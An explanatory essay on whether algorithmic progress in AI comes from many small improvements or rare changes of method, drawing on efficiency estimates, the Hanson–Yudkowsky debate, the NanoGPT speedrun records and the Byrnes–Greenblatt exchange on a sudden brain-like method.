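# Small improvements or rare breakthroughs: how algorithmic progress in AI arrives, and how to forecast it

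## What algorithmic progress is and what it means for it to be smooth

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It happens as developers find better network designs, training procedures and ways of choosing training text. Along with the use of more chips, it is a main reason why language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved so quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computation for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year.

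Researchers mostly agree that progress is fast but disagree about what it consists of. Some see many modest improvements, none of which matters much alone. Others see a few large changes of method with small refinements in between. Their usual example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. A third group accepts that there are large changes but thinks slow adoption and growing compute spread their effects into a steady trend. The disagreement matters for forecasting because, if rare changes account for most progress, the next one could cut the cost of training a powerful model tenfold and might be hard to predict from the recent trend.

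### Training compute and the performance curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model the total is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

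With the method held fixed, more compute buys better performance along a fairly regular curve. One common yardstick is loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 describes it well:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. Test scores follow a similar pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, and found that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points.

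A better method shifts this curve to the left, so a developer can reach the same score with less compute, or a higher score with the same compute. If the new curve is parallel to the old one, the method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Some methods also tilt the curve, so that this factor grows with compute. These are called scale-dependent improvements.

### Compute-equivalent gain and log-gain

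The size of the shift is called the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it as a common unit for comparing techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. It works equally well for training methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the general definition: a new method has a gain of $f(C)$ if training with it on $C/f(C)$ of compute matches the old method on $C$. For example, if the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 5 × 10²³, the gain is 2.

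Experimenters can measure such gains directly, at least on small models. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab describes one experiment in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for the newsletter of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Josephson and colleagues built several well-known improvements into a scaled-down version of the 2019 model GPT-2, then worked out how much more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without each one.

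When methods are combined, their gains multiply. If a second method has a gain of 3, it cuts the remaining 5 × 10²³ FLOP to a third, and the two methods together have a gain of 6. The logarithms of the gains add, so log-gain is the natural unit for dividing credit among methods. In base 10, the two log-gains here are 0.30 and 0.48, which sum to 0.78, the logarithm of 6. A method with a gain of 10 has a log-gain of 1, the same as about 24 successive improvements of 10 percent each.

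The effects of real methods overlap, so multiplying their separate gains only approximates the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, which gave a predicted gain of 21.7-fold. When they tested the whole set together, the gain was 7.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this was about a third less than predicted.

### How fast the curve has moved

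Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. It replaces parameters and data in the loss formula above with "effective" parameters and data, which grow exponentially with the calendar year even when the real $N$ and $D$ stay fixed. The growth rates that best fit the evaluations measure the pace of progress. Across many versions of the formula, the compute needed for a fixed loss halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year.

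The 90 percent interval runs from 2 to 22 months. In yearly terms that is anything from 64-fold down to about 1.5-fold, so the famous 8 months is the middle of a very wide range. (In an earlier preprint Ho and colleagues had given a narrower one, 5 to 14 months.)

The same work is the source of the much-quoted 22,000-fold total gain. Later authors usually say it covers 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023 by extrapolating the trend over nine years, which they called naive. They did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, partly because nobody in 2014 trained old-style models on modern amounts of compute, so there is nothing to compare at that scale.

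Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a deeper problem. The formula makes efficiency depend only on the date, which assumes that all labs have equally good methods in a given year. In fact, labs' methods differ, and labs choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the most skilled labs also train on the largest datasets, the fit attributes some of the effect of skill to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If skilled labs instead use smaller datasets because they can beat their rivals without more data, the fit underestimates the effect of data, attributes too much improvement to the passage of time, and overestimates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45 percent a year, but the estimate was 16.5 percent when skill and dataset size had a correlation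 of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5.

Whitfill had one clue about which of these happened in the real data. Controlled experiments, which hold the method fixed, give an exponent $\beta$ of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated growth rate has $\beta$ in its denominator, so a first guess is that the rate is nine times too high. Because this correction applies to the growth rate, it shrinks the total gain by much more than a factor of nine. It would turn 2.8-fold a year into about 12 percent a year, and a total gain of 22,000-fold into roughly 3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain than that, 7.9-fold, on very small models alone, so the full correction is probably too severe. Whitfill did not rely on it either, since the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons.

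Several later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues used their capability scale to estimate how much the best models improved beyond what their extra compute would explain. They found about sixfold progress a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50, depending on which family of Llama models they used to judge what compute alone achieves. Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in 2026 and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. His guess covers all training compute, including the later stages in which models learn to reason, and counts better data as progress. He presents it as a personal judgement that could shift from day to day.

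The review acknowledges that Whitfill's objection could be devastating and rests its case partly on agreement between different methods. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the pre-training estimates the review compares come from observing finished models, and Whitfill's problem can affect any of them. A simpler comparison in the same review is more reassuring. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho calculates that this implies progress of two- to fivefold a year, and the evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than severalfold a year.

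### Three questions inside "smooth or lumpy"

A fast average pace is compatible with almost any pattern underneath. The 2024 estimate cannot settle the matter, because Ho and colleagues assumed a steady exponential from the start. Arguments about whether progress is smooth also tend to run together three questions:

- Do a few innovations supply most of the total log-gain?
- Does the measured curve jump?
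- Can anyone predict the next gain?

Suppose the training compute needed to reach a fixed score falls 1,000-fold over a decade, a log-gain of 3. One method contributes a factor of 100, or two thirds of the log-gain, and twenty small ones share the remaining factor of 10. Progress is then highly concentrated, but the curve may or may not jump. If every developer adopts the large method in the same month, the curve drops by the equivalent of nearly seven years of average progress. If developers adopt it one after another over six years, or its full benefit appears only as models grow, there may be no visible jump.

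Conversely, small improvements can produce a sudden drop in the curve. Thirty methods with a 1.26-fold gain each multiply to the same factor of 1,000, and none of them is a breakthrough. But if ten of them sit unused until one lab combines them in a single new model, the curve falls tenfold at once.

Smoothness is also different from predictability. A field that produced a tenfold gain exactly every forty months would be very lumpy but very easy to forecast. A field with a smooth record could still have an uncertain future, because its next gains depend on a method that nobody has found yet. Forecasters may also predict the total gain correctly without knowing which method will produce it.

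For language models, the answers to the three questions already differ. On concentration, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer brought a 9.6-fold gain (90 percent interval 4.3 to 34.5). That is about 23 percent of their 22,000-fold total on a log scale, which is a large share for one idea but well under half. On jumps, they tested whether the pace changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 stood out, and they warned that they had too little data to detect modest changes.

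Newer data look more like a change in slope than a jump. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capabilities at the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This is suggestive at best, since their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none. They then tested a straight-line forecast from the data available in September 2024, just before models trained to reason at length appeared. They chose that date as close to the worst possible one, yet the forecast was only slightly too low over the following year. This is a mild success for extrapolation, but the trend includes growth in compute as well as better methods, so it is weaker evidence about algorithms than about AI progress as a whole.

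A single comparison between models can also suggest a jump that didn't happen. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Ho points out in the Epoch AI review that if this difference reflected a month of algorithmic progress, the annual rate would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. More likely, one lab was more efficient than the other.

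### Heavy tails

Whether a few innovations supply most of the gain depends on how much innovations differ in size. Many quantities cluster around a typical value. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of human height, where the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. The populations of American towns and cities, by contrast, differ by a factor of at least 150,000. City sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, where very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution (the bell curve) or an exponential one.

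An appendix to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) uses American heights to compare a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed power law. Heights closely follow a normal distribution. If they followed a power law with about the same average, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

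In a power law, the tail exponent determines how quickly large values become rare. If the exponent is $a$, the chance of exceeding a value $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-a}$, so doubling $x$ halves the chance when $a$ is 1 and quarters it when $a$ is 2. A lower exponent means more extreme values. Newman quotes a related number that is higher by one, so his figure of 2.3 for American cities corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.3. At an exponent of 1.1, roughly that of large American fortunes, the top fifth holds about 86 percent of the total. At 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average, and a sample's average can jump when a new record value appears.

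For algorithms, the difference between a heavy tail in the gains and one in the log-gains matters a great deal. Suppose gains follow a power law that starts at 1 and has an exponent of 2. One method in 100 then reaches a tenfold gain, and one in 10,000 reaches a hundredfold gain. But total progress is the sum of the log-gains, and these follow an ordinary exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail. The top fifth of methods would supply about half of the total progress, and the top 1 percent less than 6 percent. A handful of methods out of hundreds would supply most of the total only if the log-gains themselves had a heavy tail, which is a much stronger claim than that some methods are far better than others.

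## The case that progress comes from many small improvements

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known defender of this view. In a long-running debate with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson has argued that AI advances the way most technology does, through modest improvements by many people. He calls the alternative "lumpy" progress, where a few large innovations provide most of the value. If progress were very lumpy, one team could make a large advance and leap far ahead of everyone else.

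We should also expect fewer surprises if progress is less lumpy. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, Hanson supposes that the average estimate for human-level AI is 200 years from now. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, including next year. If it takes many small steps, it will take 200 years, give or take about 10 percent, and won't arrive next year. For example, a hundred steps in sequence, each with a random wait averaging two years, take 200 years on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 years.

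Hanson himself thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast is separate from the argument about lumps.

### Hanson's argument

The argument starts from research on innovation in general, which Hanson summarizes as "most innovation is lots of little things", with occasional bigger ones. One example is a graph of the performance of the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800. The graph has bumps, but Hanson recalls that the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total rise.

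Even a big insight usually needs many small, complementary ones before it works well. People find those over years, so the benefits of the big insight tend to arrive gradually.

Hanson claims that progress in computing follows much the same pattern. He grants that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professional Go players, was a lump, but says it was no larger than other lumps in the previous 70 years of computer innovation. He made the same argument when Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, as evidence of lumpy progress. On this argument, we should expect AI progress to be about as lumpy as before by default, and people who expect something different need to show why AI is an exception.

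This is a reasonable default, but it is weaker than it first sounds. "As lumpy as before" allows for an occasional very large advance, and Hanson accepts that these happen. The argument also relies on a general reading of the innovation literature, and Hanson offers few numbers in the interview. A forecaster can't estimate the chance of a tenfold gain in the next five years from the claim that most of the value lies in small things.

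### The citation test

In 2018 Hanson proposed using existing citation data to test whether AI progress is unusually lumpy, meaning that more of it comes from a few large advances than in other fields. Larger advances tend to attract more citations, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have its citations concentrated on unusually few papers. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same in most fields, and is close to a lognormal (one where the logarithms follow a normal distribution). Hanson challenged people who believe AI progress is lumpy to show that recent machine-learning papers depart from this distribution, and predicted that the papers would not.

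Nobody seems to have published that comparison. In the interview with AI Impacts the following year, Hanson still relied on the general finding that citation inequality is about the same in every field.

Even a clear result might not mean much, because citations may track only the rank of an advance within its field, a problem Hanson raised soon after proposing the test. Suppose the three best methods in one field bring gains of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, and the three best in another bring gains of 100, 10 and 2. If researchers in both fields cite the best method 1,000 times, the second 500 and the third 300, the two citation curves are identical although progress is far lumpier in the second field. This seems fairly plausible, since researchers have limited room for references and will cite the best available method whether it is slightly or vastly better, but Hanson thought it would be a surprising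 coincidence. He suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

The finding that citation inequality is the same in all fields doesn't show that this inequality is low. Hanson's conclusion also requires the separate claim that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations.

### Small improvements in industry

Studies of factories avoid the problem with citations, because they measure what each change did to costs. The classic one is Hollander's *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965). Hollander used thirty years of cost data from several DuPont plants making rayon, an artificial fibre, and interviews with the plants' staff to measure how much each source of improvement contributed to efficiency. Economists usually cite the study for the finding that minor technical changes, added together, cut costs more than the major ones did. They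 cite John Enos's work on oil refining for a similar result about improvements made to refining processes after their introduction.

These studies are good evidence that small changes can add up to a lot. But a study of rayon plants starts after rayon was invented. Its cost data can be used to compare large and small changes to the spinning process, but not to measure the value of having rayon at all. The equivalent for language models would be to measure progress only from 2018, when the transformer already existed, and then report that most of it came from refinements.

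### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed record of small improvements in AI comes from a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) set the task of training a language model as fast as possible, on eight Nvidia H100 chips, to a loss of 3.28 or lower on a fixed sample of web text. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants publish the code for every new record, and the next contestant builds on it.

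The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. By January 2025 it was just under 3 minutes, and in October 2026 Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported a run of 6.7 seconds. That is about 400 times as fast as the start, after nearly 100 records. The times that Jordan and Brunborg list allow a rough division of the credit:

| Stage | Improvements | Time | Speed-up | Median cut per record | Share of total log-gain |
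|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 45 min to 176 s | 15.3× | 8% | 45% |
| Next 70 records | 70 | 181 s to 67.6 s | 2.7× | 1% | 16% |
| Second-latest record | 1 | 67.6 s to 39.9 s | 1.7× | 41% | 9% |
| Latest record | 1 | 39.9 s to 6.7 s | 6.0× | 83% | 30% |

(Changes to the timing rules and newer software added about five seconds between the first two stages.)

For two years this seemed to fit Hanson's view almost perfectly. No single record halved the time. In the long middle stage, contestants trimmed about a second at a time by fusing two operations on the chip, storing numbers less precisely or dropping a layer. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes part of this period. Many of the changes, it notes, had not been published outside the contest's own code, so a count of citations would have missed them.

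Some early steps were much larger than the rest. Tuning the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and adopting a newer way of encoding word order cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4. Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into updates), cut it to 24.9. A bundle of four changes to the network later took it from 22.3 to 15.2. A cut from 10.8 to 8.2 came mainly from new shortcut connections between layers, and a more efficient way of handling long stretches of text took the time from 7.2 to 5.0. These five records supplied 43 percent of the log-gain from the first 90 improvements, so the gains were fairly concentrated even before the recent jumps.

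Muon also illustrates Hanson's point about complementary insights. A week after Muon appeared, improvements to it cut training time by another 10 percent. The week after that, spreading its extra computation across the eight chips helped cut training time by a further 14 percent.

The last two records look quite different. The second-latest combined at least six changes, including a way to compute the output that uses less compute early in training, a large table of word sequences and a new set of optimizer changes. This large improvement consisted largely of smaller ones, and the curve of records would have been smoother if a contestant had submitted them separately.

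Brunborg's record came mostly from adding a lookup table of which token tends to follow each sequence of tokens in a large body of text. Brunborg built the table using the computer's ordinary processors, which had been nearly idle during training. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps most with text that recurs only occasionally, which models are bad at memorising. On some passages from books and web pages that appear one to five times in the table's source text, the hints reduced loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. But most of the overall gain came from ordinary short phrases.

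A sixfold step is very hard to reconcile with all the gains coming from the same well-behaved distribution. The first 90 improvements had an average gain of about 4 percent, and the latest one is 43 times as large on a logarithmic scale. If log-gains followed an exponential distribution with that average, the chance of any given record being so large would be $e^{-43}$, or effectively zero. That probability is not a literal estimate, because the real distribution changed over time and contestants chose how to bundle their ideas. Still, a step this large is consistent with a heavy tail in the log-gains.

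The gain may not be purely algorithmic. The lookup table draws on 37 billion tokens, far more than the model trains on, so part of the improvement comes from access to more text.

### How far the gains carry over to larger models

Jordan concedes that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at scale, particularly those that force extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the size of its outputs. But Jordan tested the October 2024 version on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as large. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. On the small model, the same version was roughly 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. The two figures are measured differently, but they suggest that most of the early gain carried over to the larger model.

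*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a broader analysis by the same team as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, supports this. It found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, slightly larger in the small model. Although the contest measures seconds rather than training compute, the paper estimated that nearly all the speed-up came from using fewer operations, with only a factor of 1.1 from running the same operations faster.

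The same analysis treats the 2024 baseline as roughly the state of the art in 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and spreads the total gain over the seven years since, which gives 1.6-fold progress a year. That estimate predates the last two records. With them included, the same calculation on training time gives about 2.4-fold a year. Leaving out only Brunborg's record lowers this to 1.8-fold, so one entry out of nearly 100 can change the estimated pace of the whole period.

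Many of the improvements have already spread beyond the contest to a separate project called nanochat. According to Andrej Karpathy, who built the speedrun's baseline, training a model that beats the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 with nanochat in January 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026). That is a 600-fold fall, or 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper chips explain a good part of this. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the price of computation fell roughly 11-fold, which leaves about 1.8-fold a year for everything else.

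All of this evidence comes from small models, and the contest's design favours small steps. Its rules fix the chips, the target and the text, and its model is already a transformer. A method that only helps with a thousand times more compute would not set a record here. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found no speedrun method that clearly became more valuable with scale, and its author suspects that changes at the largest scales may dominate progress overall. The list of records also leaves out failed ideas, so it shows the size of successful steps but not how much luck or effort each one took.

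### What the view predicts

If most progress comes from small improvements, removing the single best method from a modern training recipe should reduce the total log-gain by only a modest share. The training compute needed for a given score should keep falling at something like its recent rate, and forecasting errors should stay small over a few years. A lab that finds a new trick should gain a lead of months at most, since the trick is one of dozens.

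Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of big, lumpy innovations making a large difference to a system's performance could change his mind about this view. The clearest example would be an ablation on a large model showing that one method is worth a factor of ten or more. Several such methods would be much stronger evidence against the view than one, since even Hanson expects an occasional outlier. A sudden fall in the compute needed to train one model would not refute the view if it came from many improvements combined, as in the second-latest speedrun record.

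Brunborg's hints are an easy place to start. Large models train on far more text and memorise more of it, so the lookup table may help them less. Training models of increasing size with and without the table would show whether the sixfold gain shrinks as models grow.

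## The case that progress comes from rare changes of method

The opposing view holds that a field progresses mainly when someone replaces its central method. Researchers then refine the new method, but they soon find most of the available improvements, and progress slows until the next replacement. On this view, the transformer matters more than the hundreds of adjustments that followed it, and a forecaster who extrapolates from those adjustments will fail to predict the next change as large as the transformer.

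Yudkowsky defended a version of this view in a debate with Hanson that began in 2008 and is collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson doubted that a system's basic design, or "architecture", mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. Yudkowsky answered that humans seemed to have a better design than chimpanzees, and that this mattered a lot. Hanson thought this was a one-time gain that let humans start accumulating culture. He later told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him.

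### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and had learned partly from records of expert games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself, starting from random play. It passed the best humans after three days.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson's account implied that the knowledge of Go that human players had built up over centuries should take an AI a lot of time and resources to replace. DeepMind discarded all of it and the program got better. The system was also simple, and it came from one lab, not from a market of suppliers who each contributed a component. In about two years, Go programs had gone from nowhere near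 beating a professional to far beyond any human.

Hanson accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a large advance but denied that it should change anyone's mind much. He argued that one unusually large earthquake or terrorist attack barely changes a sensible estimate of how large such events tend to be, and that the same is true of one large AI advance, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the ordinary pattern of innovation produces an average of one advance of this size per decade, and a lumpier pattern produces three. The chance of seeing at least one in a decade is then 63 percent under the ordinary pattern and 95 percent under the lumpy one, so seeing at least one multiplies the odds of the lumpy pattern by only 1.5. Seeing at least two multiplies them by 3. But if the ordinary pattern produces such an advance only once in 200 years on average, seeing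 at least one in a decade multiplies the odds by nearly 20. Hanson's reply therefore works only if his view already allowed for advances this large.

Hanson's comparisons also fit poorly with his own position. The few largest earthquakes release most of the total energy. Hanson was only making a point about evidence, but if AI advances really were distributed like earthquakes, most of the value would come from the few largest advances.

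Hanson also replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool that beats humans at a particular task. Computer science already had many of these, such as tools for sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Most software needs complicated combinations of tools, and he expected the same of any system that could do most jobs in the economy. So one more tool, however good, is weak evidence about whether a single discovery could supply all those still missing.

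I think the Go result supports Yudkowsky on the point that a general learning method can replace a lot of knowledge about one subject, but that is a narrower point than he wanted.

DeepMind discarded human knowledge of Go but still used existing machine learning methods, including tree search and a network design called the ResNet. The result also doesn't provide a figure for compute-equivalent gain, so nobody can place it on the same scale as the transformer.

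The transformer is a good candidate for Hanson's second lump. Google researchers published it four months before AlphaGo Zero, although few people could have known then how much it would matter.

### Byrnes's estimate

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, made a more quantitative case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He separates the core learning method (the network's design, the optimizer and so on) from better data, longer inputs, tuning for particular chips, and later training such as teaching models to reason. He sees two important events in the core category and not much else.

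The two changes of method are the switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Until then, developers followed a rule that made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted for years because it cost little until training runs became huge and finding it required many expensive runs.

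He estimates that everything else since 2018 has produced a gain of perhaps tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. The largest part is mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of the network for each token, which he puts at two- to threefold. Five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured give less than 1.5-fold combined, and he allows another twofold for tricks they didn't test. Multiplying the upper ends of these estimates gives a ninefold gain.

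This makes progress look very concentrated. If the transformer's gain was 9.6-fold, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it matches the gain from all later core improvements combined, excluding the 2022 correction. In their own total, though, the transformer's share was only 23 percent.

Byrnes, following Gundlach and colleagues, explains how one change can look like years of steady progress. Suppose the transformer beats the LSTM, the older network it replaced, by some factor at 2018 scale and by ten times that factor at 2025 scale. A developer who switched in 2018 and then only added compute would seem to gain a further tenfold by 2025, or 39 percent a year, without changing the algorithm.

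By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find improvements, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes of about twofold, and "every once in a while very large ones (~10x)". He guessed that the total gain was about fourfold a year. Byrnes takes this to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years. He finds that incredible and suspects double counting. For example, a company that buys more chips may find that they spend more time waiting for each other, so that it uses 40 percent of their capacity instead of 60. If its engineers restore the 60 percent, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although an outsider would see only an increase in compute.

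Several readers objected that Amodei's fourfold figure was a guess about the current rate, not the rate over all seven years. His description also doesn't clearly support either side. About 13 gains of 1.2-fold compound to a tenfold gain, so small improvements contribute more in total only if a lab finds more than about 13 of them for each very large one. Amodei doesn't say how many labs find.

Byrnes admits that his tenfold estimate is a rough guess. He has never trained a language model, and he wrote the essay quickly. His first version put the figure at three- to fivefold, and he raised it after readers pointed out what he had missed. One reader listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and credited the Muon optimizer alone with about a twofold gain. Another warned that experiments on small models can miss gains that appear only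 at larger scales.

The scope of Byrnes's estimate matters even more than his guess of 30 percent a year. One reader argued that the total should include training models to reason, because this training lets a small model match a much larger one that lacks it. Byrnes agrees that such training and better data are important, but his figure excludes both, so it doesn't directly contradict estimates of overall progress that include them.

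### How soon a method reaches its ceiling

Byrnes cares about these numbers because of an older debate about how much a new method can be improved. One side, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people quite quickly get close to the most efficient way of doing something with the data and hardware they have. Christiano argued in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's computers, data and non-AI software, could plausibly come close to the state of the art in three years. The other side expects a huge number of possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together make a method orders of magnitude more efficient.

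Byrnes expects algorithmic improvements to reach a ceiling quickly, except for changes of method that are hard to discover. He thinks the history of language models favours a quick ceiling, though he calls this fairly weak evidence. The case for rare changes of method is most persuasive in this form, because if small improvements are real but soon run out, rare new methods must supply most of the long-run gain.

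The NanoGPT speedrun is a partial test, and it fits neither side well. Even before Brunborg's record, contestants had made a 2019-style transformer train nearly 70 times as fast. A method near its limit shouldn't have had that much room for improvement. But a loose group of enthusiasts found the improvements in about two years, with far less work than thousands of person-years.

### Why Byrnes expects a sudden change

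In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) thinks the quick ceiling matters most for a method that doesn't exist yet. He argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design allowed humans to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes thinks that if researchers worked out how the cortex learns, they could train a human-level system on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022.

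He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, it will take 0 to 30 more person-years of research, and at most about two years, to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in essentially every field. He reasons that language models get useful abilities early by imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from scratch. By the time it could do something that language models can't, most of the hard work would be over. It would also need little data or compute, so researchers could test improvements quickly.

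Byrnes argues that a method this good could still be undiscovered, even with so much money at stake. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that mathematicians had not solved despite a million-dollar prize. A solution can be simple and still be hard to find. He expects people to find the new method, with language models only as a helpful tool in the search.

### Greenblatt's objections

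Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes in detail. He leaves open whether language models will reach superintelligence, but his main point is that even a very different method would first appear in a weaker form, and that developers would combine it with language models or run it on enormous clusters to make up for its inefficiency. He expects someone to use a much larger machine to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The new method might therefore speed up the existing trend without arriving suddenly.

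Greenblatt also doubts that a method with a simple core would be quick to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet today's models took many years of work to develop. A new method might begin a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and closing that gap would take time.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt expects developers to train brain-like systems on human data as well, which would give the systems useful abilities sooner and make progress more gradual. Byrnes thinks this training would interfere with learning. He argues that a thoughtful person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, and that a reflex to repeat it would not help them learn. Greenblatt replies that language models do more than repeat, since learning from random code repositories makes them better at quite different tasks.

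Byrnes and Greenblatt both use AlphaZero, the general game-playing successor to AlphaGo Zero, as an example. Byrnes says that it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimates that the second step took 30 to 300 times as much compute, and notes that earlier Go and chess programs took years to pass through the human range. Byrnes suggests that language models correspond to those earlier programs. Greenblatt points out that, if so, language models should automate a large share of human work before the new method arrives, whereas Byrnes pictures the breakthrough happening in a largely unchanged world.

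Greenblatt is more convincing about how a new method would enter use, because developers with large clusters have every reason to try a promising idea on them early. His objections are weaker evidence that no such method exists. They are also compatible with a fast transition, which he expects to take from six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

### What LeCun and Sutskever are building

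Two of the best-known AI researchers have founded companies on the premise that AI needs a new approach. One is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

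AMI Labs is building "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. LeCun's preferred design, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel. He argued in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of the speech, reports his favourite comparison, that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

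The comparison shows a real gap in how efficiently people and machines learn, but it overstates the teenager's efficiency by leaving out some sixteen years already spent learning how objects move. LeCun would probably say that people acquire a world model during those years. Even if so, it is unclear whether machines need a new method to acquire one or just more suitable data.

Others have made similar moves. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who, in his eighth year of studying language models, began to feel he was reaching a dead end.

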